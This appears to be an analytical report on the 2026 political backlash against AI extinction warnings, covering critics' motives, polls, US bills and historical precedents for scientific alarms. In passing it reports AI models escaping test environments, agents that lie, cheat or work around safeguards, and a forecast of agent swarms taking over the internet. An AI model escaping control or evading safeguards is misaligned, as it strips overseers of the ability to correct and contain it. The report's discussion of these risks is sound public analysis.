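On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that in "6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" without guardrails, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That period runs from March to September 2027, so this prediction is still open too. It will be hard to score, because a swarm might be capable of such an attack without anyone launching one. Altman supported him, writing that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

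### The backlash

On 14 September Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang has also called the risks overblown. Nvidia makes its money from AI chips, and a slowdown in AI development would reduce its sales.

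*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put warnings about AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia. His ally Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested that September's uproar was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections.

The administration's actions were less dismissive than its language. On 29 September, after a summit with technology executives, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". Technology companies signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump chose a more ambitious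 name, whereas researchers in the 1980s had renamed their work to escape AI's reputation for overpromising. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

### What the critics say

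Some critics think the extinction estimates rest on authority rather than evidence. Ball, a science writer, complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims of Coxon and Hubinger came from, because they assumed the people who make the technology know best. He blames an industry that has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the right response is to challenge this framing rather than argue about the probabilities.

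Ball is right that knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on the survival of civilisation, but whether a claim is true does not depend on who makes it. Someone who refuses to discuss probabilities has no way to decide how much money or regulation the risk deserves. The extinction estimates are speculative, but the companies' reports of models escaping from test environments described events that had already happened.

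A second charge is that the warnings are a sales pitch. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history will be impressed to hear that it could end the human race. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Serazio recalls that prominent people called for a pause in equally alarming terms in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. He accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

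This version of the charge is careful, and it could be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. But his own research provides some evidence against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasized themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, advertisers would probably have used it. Fear might still attract investors, but they also have to consider that a frightened government could restrict the product.

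*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out a third charge, which follows from that possibility. According to this charge, frightened voters demand regulation, the largest companies help write it, and complying then costs so much that no newcomer can compete. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been under way for a long time, though he also joined the calls for more government oversight that month.

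Musk was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had looked at who shared Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. Thayer found accounts belonging to people already worried about extinction, and he traced their funding to the same networks that had backed AI companies. Those networks include Coefficient Giving, which gives away money Dustin Moskovitz made by co-founding Facebook, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors include Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic. They say they did so to help steer the company, but they could still profit from rules that hurt its rivals.

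The conflict of interest is real, but the early sharing is weak evidence of a plot, because people who worry about AI would be the first to pass on such a post anyway. The critics also contradict one another, since a plan to destroy the AI industry can't also be a plan to make its leaders rich. Thayer thought the aim was to "regulate AI into oblivion", while Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

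The charge is more convincing if the companies expected the regulation to be mild. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim wants strong regulation, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than Sacks's. Many AI safety advocates also attacked the draft, which suggests they were not simply working for Anthropic.

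Marcus, who wants more work on AI safety, makes a different complaint. He thinks people who announced that human-level AI was close gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they needed the technology. He also worries that nobody will listen when human-level AI does arrive, a "cry wolf" effect that researchers have studied with tornado warnings. His first point is plausible but hard to test, since the companies also attracted money by selling products that people used.

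### The replies

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charges about motive. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has his own reputation to defend. He first argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

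The survey is useful evidence that concern extends well beyond a few companies. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because these researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. In the previous survey, in 2023, the share who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so small differences between surveys mean little.

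Several people also risked or gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. This is good evidence that they were sincere, since someone promoting a company's shares would normally keep their own. Anyone who argues that AI executives exaggerate the danger for profit also has to explain why Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

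Alexander's second argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence at length in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was already saying that rival organisations needed to cooperate on safety. This makes it very unlikely that he invented the fear to raise money for Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021.

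Alexander concludes that all the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". He makes a strong case against a deliberate plot, but not against Serazio's claim that a sincere warning can also be good for business. The leaked bill also showed that a leader's sincerity in 2013 does not guarantee that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will support strict rules in 2026.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accuses the people who alleged a coordinated campaign of running one themselves. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, so he is not neutral either. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much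 AI risk research, a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, to political groups that the AI industry supports, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. Johnston also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

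Johnston's figures establish that people with money at stake did much to spread the backlash, but they are weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. He searched for accounts promoting the backlash's message, so he was bound to find accounts that agreed with one another, and a post with 173 million views would have provoked a burst of replies without any organisation. If he had used the same method on the other side, he would probably have found a similar cluster with links to Moskovitz and Tallinn. He accepts that many well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, so knowing who paid for an argument does little to help readers judge it.

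### Public opinion

The backlash did not make most Americans less afraid of AI. At the end of September, 73% were concerned that it might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If about 30% of those polled were Republicans, more than half of the Republicans must have supported the standards, even if everyone else did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

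Concern about AI has become much more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. The latest figures on that question are 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a later poll, taken a few days after Trump's "hoax" posts, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

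Trump's posts can't explain the whole gap. The first comparison covers three years, and conservatives were about as worried at the end as at the beginning. Liberals became more worried, perhaps because they distrusted an administration so enthusiastic about AI. The gap still makes the field more vulnerable, because a party whose voters care less about a risk can oppose research on it without losing much support.

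All of these polls measure fear of AI, not trust in the people who study its risks. Someone can fear AI and still think that Hubinger or Amodei is exaggerating to attract investors. To find out whether the backlash damaged trust, pollsters would need to ask Americans about AI scientists again, as Walter and colleagues did in 2025.

### Money and recruits

It is too early to measure the effect on funding and recruitment. If a foundation refused a grant in October, or a student chose a safer subject, annual figures will not reflect it until 2027.

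The field's funding probably protects it better than AI's did in the 1980s. Much of the money comes from a few private donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz, who decided years ago that the subject mattered and do not need votes. DARPA's cuts affected most of the laboratories that depended on it, but no president can cut these donors' grants. But critics can use the donors' investments to question the independence of the research, and the donors would have less to give if AI companies lost value.

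The backlash could also hurt researchers who never forecast a catastrophe. One of the nine lines of attack that Johnston tracked targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. He suspects that Amodei's essay had drawn attention to such groups. METR's measurements would be useful even to someone who thought the risk of extinction was zero, so losing funding or staff because of Coxon's or Amodei's claims would be a clear case of spillover. So far it has attracted hostile posts, which don't amount to such a loss.

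### Congress and the White House

Legislation is the best evidence that the field has gained influence. By early December, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The article appeared in Transformer, which openly welcomed the proposals.

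Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed other people.

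The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon and Amodei had asked for. It would let the government impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies and require them to keep meaningful human oversight. Officials could use these powers to stop a company from handing its AI research entirely to AI. However, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the period Amodei gave for his swarm.

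None of the three bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that congressional committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Partisan hostility may already be depriving the field of votes needed to pass any of these bills.

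It is also hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the bills. Lawmakers had the summer's break-outs and the attack on Hugging Face to worry about, and they might have written similar bills even if Coxon had left Anthropic quietly. But the backlash did not stop them from proposing stronger rules than before.

The White House also acted despite the backlash. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created three weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will need people experienced in testing whether a model is dangerous, and many such people work in AI risk research.

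## What the earlier cases imply for AI risk research

In 2026, AI risk research gained both influence and powerful opponents in Washington. Expert systems, cold fusion and nanotechnology are useful precedents only to the extent that AI risk research resembles them. It resembles them most in how outsiders heard about it and least in the state of the technology.

### Early publicity and famous neighbours

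Alan Turing said in 1951 that if intelligent machines were possible, people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 2011 this was still a fringe topic studied by a very small community, according to Price's *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024). Its advocates then reached general readers through popular books and open letters before they had much technical work to show. Muehlhauser suspects that early publicity of this kind, along with contempt for neighbouring sciences, turned chemists against Drexler. Outsiders also know AI risk research mainly through a few people with disputed forecasts, such as Hinton, Amodei and now Coxon.

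However, AI risk research has more support from neighbouring scientists than Drexler had. Few leading chemists ever took his side, whereas the people warning about AI include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Boundary-work, or casting opponents as outside science, is much harder against people who helped build the field. Prestige doesn't always protect a scientist, as Schwinger found when he took up cold fusion, but he had few allies among physicists, whereas the 2024 survey suggests that many AI researchers share Hinton's concern.

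### A technology that keeps improving

Drexler's assemblers have looked less likely with each year that nobody has built one, whereas AI already exists, and its progress makes very powerful AI look more likely, whether or not anything terrible happens.

In 2023, people worried about AI risk disagreed about whether their credibility would last. Some feared that if dangerous AI was still decades away, the alarm of 2023 might look silly by 2028, and the politicians who had taken it seriously would be embarrassed just as the danger was growing. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive and unsettling things, so few people would decide that the alarm had been baseless. The first group answered that people who use a product every day without harm tend to think it is safe.

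AI's progress seems to have kept the concern alive so far, judging by polls from September 2026. But the field's credibility now depends partly on other people's products. Sacks used the disappointment over GPT-5 against AI risk researchers, who had neither built nor promoted it. A longer slump in AI could hurt them in the same way, however good their own work is.

### Companies that study their own risks

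AI companies employ many of the people who study AI's dangers, and some of the largest outside donors to this research have invested in those companies. The nearest precedent is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes 1999 news reports that suggested the new machine might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director appointed a committee of physicists, who found this very unlikely. Another team, publishing through the European laboratory CERN, put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in 100 million and called that limit "safe and stringent".

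The physicist Adrian Kent thought it was far too high. With about six billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths was:

6 billion × (2 ÷ 100 million) = 120

Kent pointed out that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He wanted acceptable limits on risk agreed well in advance, with help from experts who had no stake in the result. The same calculation, multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the population, gives 800 million expected deaths for Hubinger's 10% and today's eight billion people. Hardly anyone has tried to set an acceptable limit for AI.

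The conflict of interest takes a different form in AI. Brookhaven's committee reassured the public about the laboratory's own machine, while Hubinger warned about his own employer's work. A warning like his is easier to believe than such a reassurance because it could cost the speaker money rather than earn it. But AI companies control much of what outsiders can test and what their own staff can publish, so outsiders can't tell which findings are missing.

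### A false alarm that did little harm

AI Impacts also describes scientists who raised an alarm about their own research and later decided they had been too worried. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but other biologists worried that the bacteria could escape and persuaded him not to. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked researchers to suspend some such experiments, and they did. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, let most of the work resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

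The experiments proved mostly safe, and many of the rules gradually became looser. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", though he still thought caution had been sensible when they had no data. The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt them much. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, and genetic engineering became a large industry. The biologists had asked for a temporary halt to particular experiments and changed their minds as evidence came in, so they never had a failed prediction to defend.

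AI researchers made a similar request in March 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Unlike the biologists' request, it was not followed by a pause. American biologists depended heavily on one public funder that could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies raise private money and compete with one another.

### The case for caution

If overpromising damages a field, people who warn about AI should also avoid claiming too much. In 2023, cautious advocates wanted colleagues to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade. They argued that the subject still needed attention because such AI might come sooner and preparations take time. They also advised against gloating, since the public could change its mind within five years, and against antagonising researchers who study present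 harms such as biased algorithms, who might by then appear to have been right.

Proposals for regulation can damage credibility in the same way as predictions. A 2023 proposal would have put strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that freely available models had already passed. Someone may propose such a rule only to guard against a small chance of disaster, but when the models turn out to be harmless, critics treat the proposal as a failed forecast.

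Giving a probability doesn't always make a warning sound cautious, though. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard such estimates as a safety alarm. Probabilities helped the forecasters in the road-salting experiment, but they were forecasting frost, which hardly anyone finds frightening.

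People also differ over when a warning is worth giving. Suppose a shepherd thinks losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill. He should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. His neighbours think it would be only ten times as bad, so they want to hear from him only above 10%. If he calls at 5%, both his call and their annoyance are reasonable given how bad each side thinks the loss would be. Similarly, someone who counts the loss of all future generations will warn about AI at odds that many voters consider too low, even if everyone agrees on how likely a disaster is.

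### The case for bluntness

Understatement can also mislead people, as when someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone calls it one challenge among many. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, accuses Anthropic's leaders of not speaking plainly about the danger. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res), he describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. He came closest to answering when he mentioned the "chance that things go wrong", which a viewer could easily have taken to mean job losses or faulty software.

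Caution also takes time. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, 94 years before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. If Kokotajlo's dates are even roughly right, AI researchers can't wait that long for a consensus.

Silence does not always protect a field either. Around 2005, some scientists who search for signals from extraterrestrials wanted to send messages too. David Brin, a science fiction author involved in the field, worried that this would attract hostile attention. He considered telling journalists but preferred to persuade colleagues in private, because a public row might hurt the field's reputation. In 2007 the field's main committee drafted a principle that a representative international body should decide whether to send messages, but the field never adopted it,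 and the two sides still disagree. Going public might also have achieved nothing, so this is only weak evidence for bluntness.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a better test, because the warning was blunt and correct. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo about six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled", Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers estimated about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times in total, and two were lost with their crews, a rate of about one in 68 flights.

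The Thiokol engineers failed to stop the launch because their listeners wanted to keep to the schedule, and softer language would hardly have helped. But speaking plainly doesn't require certainty. Hubinger's ">10%" was as blunt as anything Ehrlich wrote about famine, yet it allowed for a good chance that nothing would happen. Ehrlich's certainty made his forecast easy to refute. Advocates of caution and of bluntness could therefore agree to state risks plainly and give honest probabilities, though they would still disagree about how often to speak and how much to ask for.

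### Lending a reputation

People who blame stigma for the damage want to protect unpopular warnings, and Price has tried to do this himself. In 2012 he began planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. When Tallinn came to Cambridge that February to lecture on AI, some of the organisers worried that his topic was too "way out" for a distinguished lecture series. Price told Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey", and Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. Price says they meant the centre to be a "reputational counterweight" that would use the names of Cambridge and the centre's supporters to make neglected risks respectable enough to study.

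By the summer of 2023 the White House and Downing Street were discussing whether AI might wipe out humanity. Price thinks Cambridge may have played some part in this, especially early on, but admits that its influence would be difficult to separate from other causes. ChatGPT and Hinton's departure from Google probably mattered much more. Google's work on cold fusion is clearer evidence that a respected name can help, because the first public statements from both European projects that won grants afterwards cited the company's interest.

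Someone who lends credibility to a field can back the wrong person, as Price did with Rossi. Price limits that danger by supporting the study of a question without promising a particular answer. He says he is much more confident that AI risk needs studying than he is about what the research will find.

He also wants respected institutions to be slower to dismiss a warning. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and to deal with the harms AI was already doing. Price objected that the editors couldn't have the expertise to rule out so large a risk. For comparison he suggested commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year:

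100,000 × 365 ÷ 3 ≈ 12 million flights per accident

Price rounds this to one in 10 million, and treats it as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, a critic would have to be 99.99999% sure the technology won't do so before dismissing the danger. Hardly anyone could be that sure about a new technology. But as with cold fusion, showing that a possibility is too likely to dismiss doesn't settle how much money research on it should get.

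Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers, would prioritize suffering that AI can already cause, such as when facial recognition is used to track people and restrict their freedom. It argues that work on such problems would also reduce the risk of extinction. Price answers that regulators should deal with both kinds of risk. That is sensible where one measure addresses both, as outside testing of models might, but less helpful where the two compete for the same money.

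### Findings that others can check

On the results-and-money view, solid results matter more than any of this. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of executives ignoring a danger, and for proposing no legislation. An employee who published internal emails might well be sued, but readers did have to take much of what Coxon said on trust.

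The Manhattan Project shows how much a calculation can settle. Some of its physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and end all life. According to a conversation the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. His colleagues calculated that it was lower, and Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, later called it simply impossible. AI researchers have no agreed way to make such a calculation. In one survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Even the lower figure is far above Compton's limit:

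0.05 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 17,000 times

Researchers can test narrower questions, such as whether a model lies, cheats or works around its safeguards, and there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents doing so. But it is hard to keep up with AI, and a careful study can be out of date, or impossible to repeat, within a year. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on because they were afraid of doing their normal work without AI.

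### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text was meant to help, so its purpose was mainly to reduce stigma. It also gave no date or probability, so no later event could prove it wrong.

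*Nature* published its critical editorial within a month, and that September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's AI debate, argues that the "doomers" of 2023 went too far and caused a backlash, and offers the European Union's AI Act and a Californian safety bill as cautionary tales. California's governor vetoed the bill, but the AI Act became law, so the backlash was far from complete. Neither outcome is much evidence of the sentence's effect, because ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause had already made AI a political subject.

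### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments backed a joint assessment of the science, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, about thirty countries nominate advisers, and roughly a hundred experts contribute. Like the climate panel, it summarises research and leaves policy to governments, but delegates don't have to approve its text line by line.

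The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described the range of expert opinion on whether humans would lose control of AI rather than a single average view. Some experts thought this was unlikely, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because so much was at stake. A reader who had heard only Hinton or only LeCun would have learned how much experts disagreed.

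The International AI Safety Report's influence is harder to detect. About two weeks after the first edition came out, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the next major AI summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The report does come out much more often than the climate panel's. The second edition followed in February 2026, with two short updates in between because a yearly report was too slow for the subject.

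### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can also publish probabilities precise enough for others to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a worried forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will run a leading company's research by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it doesn't happen:

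worried forecaster: 0.40² = 0.16

sceptic: 0.05² = 0.0025

If it does happen:

worried forecaster: (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36

sceptic: (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90

The sceptic scores better if the event doesn't happen, but much worse if it does. Either forecaster may be lucky on one question, but an average over fifty would show whose judgement to trust. It would also make it harder for either side to remember only the other's mistakes. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, so the method works only for forecasts of the steps that might lead to it.

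eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the revised outlook for *AI 2027* puts autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034. Unlike the original scenario, the new outlook doesn't try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. Readers can check the claims that remain, but the revision drops the one that made the scenario famous. As eWeek's headline suggests, some readers will take any later date as a reprieve, even though the forecasters still expect the same technology.

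### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety took a more confrontational approach with *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company has used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says the centre "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre organised it.

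The centre says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Most of these charges concern the company's conduct, which outsiders can check against its share documents and policies without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

The signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years about the risk of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Researchers who focus on AI's present harms also signed, so the statement achieved some of the cooperation that cautious advocates had recommended in 2023.

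Price also signed. He had criticised *Nature* for suggesting that talk of extinction helped technology companies attract investment, and the new statement makes a similar charge against one company. But he had objected to using motives to dismiss the danger, and the statement takes the danger seriously.

The statement makes some sense as a way of limiting spillover, because it gives outsiders a reason not to treat Anthropic as typical of the field. If Anthropic caused an accident, or turned out to have exaggerated for profit, researchers elsewhere could point to their signatures. The signatories have also avoided the cryobiologists' mistake, since nobody has proposed rejecting papers because Anthropic's staff wrote them.

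The distance may still be hard for outsiders to see. Amodei signed the same centre's one-sentence statement in 2023, and Anthropic employs some of the best-known people in the field. Opponents can also quote the phrase about safety branding as proof that all talk of AI risk is marketing. Not everyone who fears advanced AI shares the signatories' view. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with "bold stands" and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

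By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. That shows the complaint had support well beyond a few rivals, but the signatories already knew the difference between Anthropic and the rest of the field, so the count doesn't show whether voters and legislators know it too. A survey could test this by asking separately about trust in AI companies and in independent AI risk researchers.
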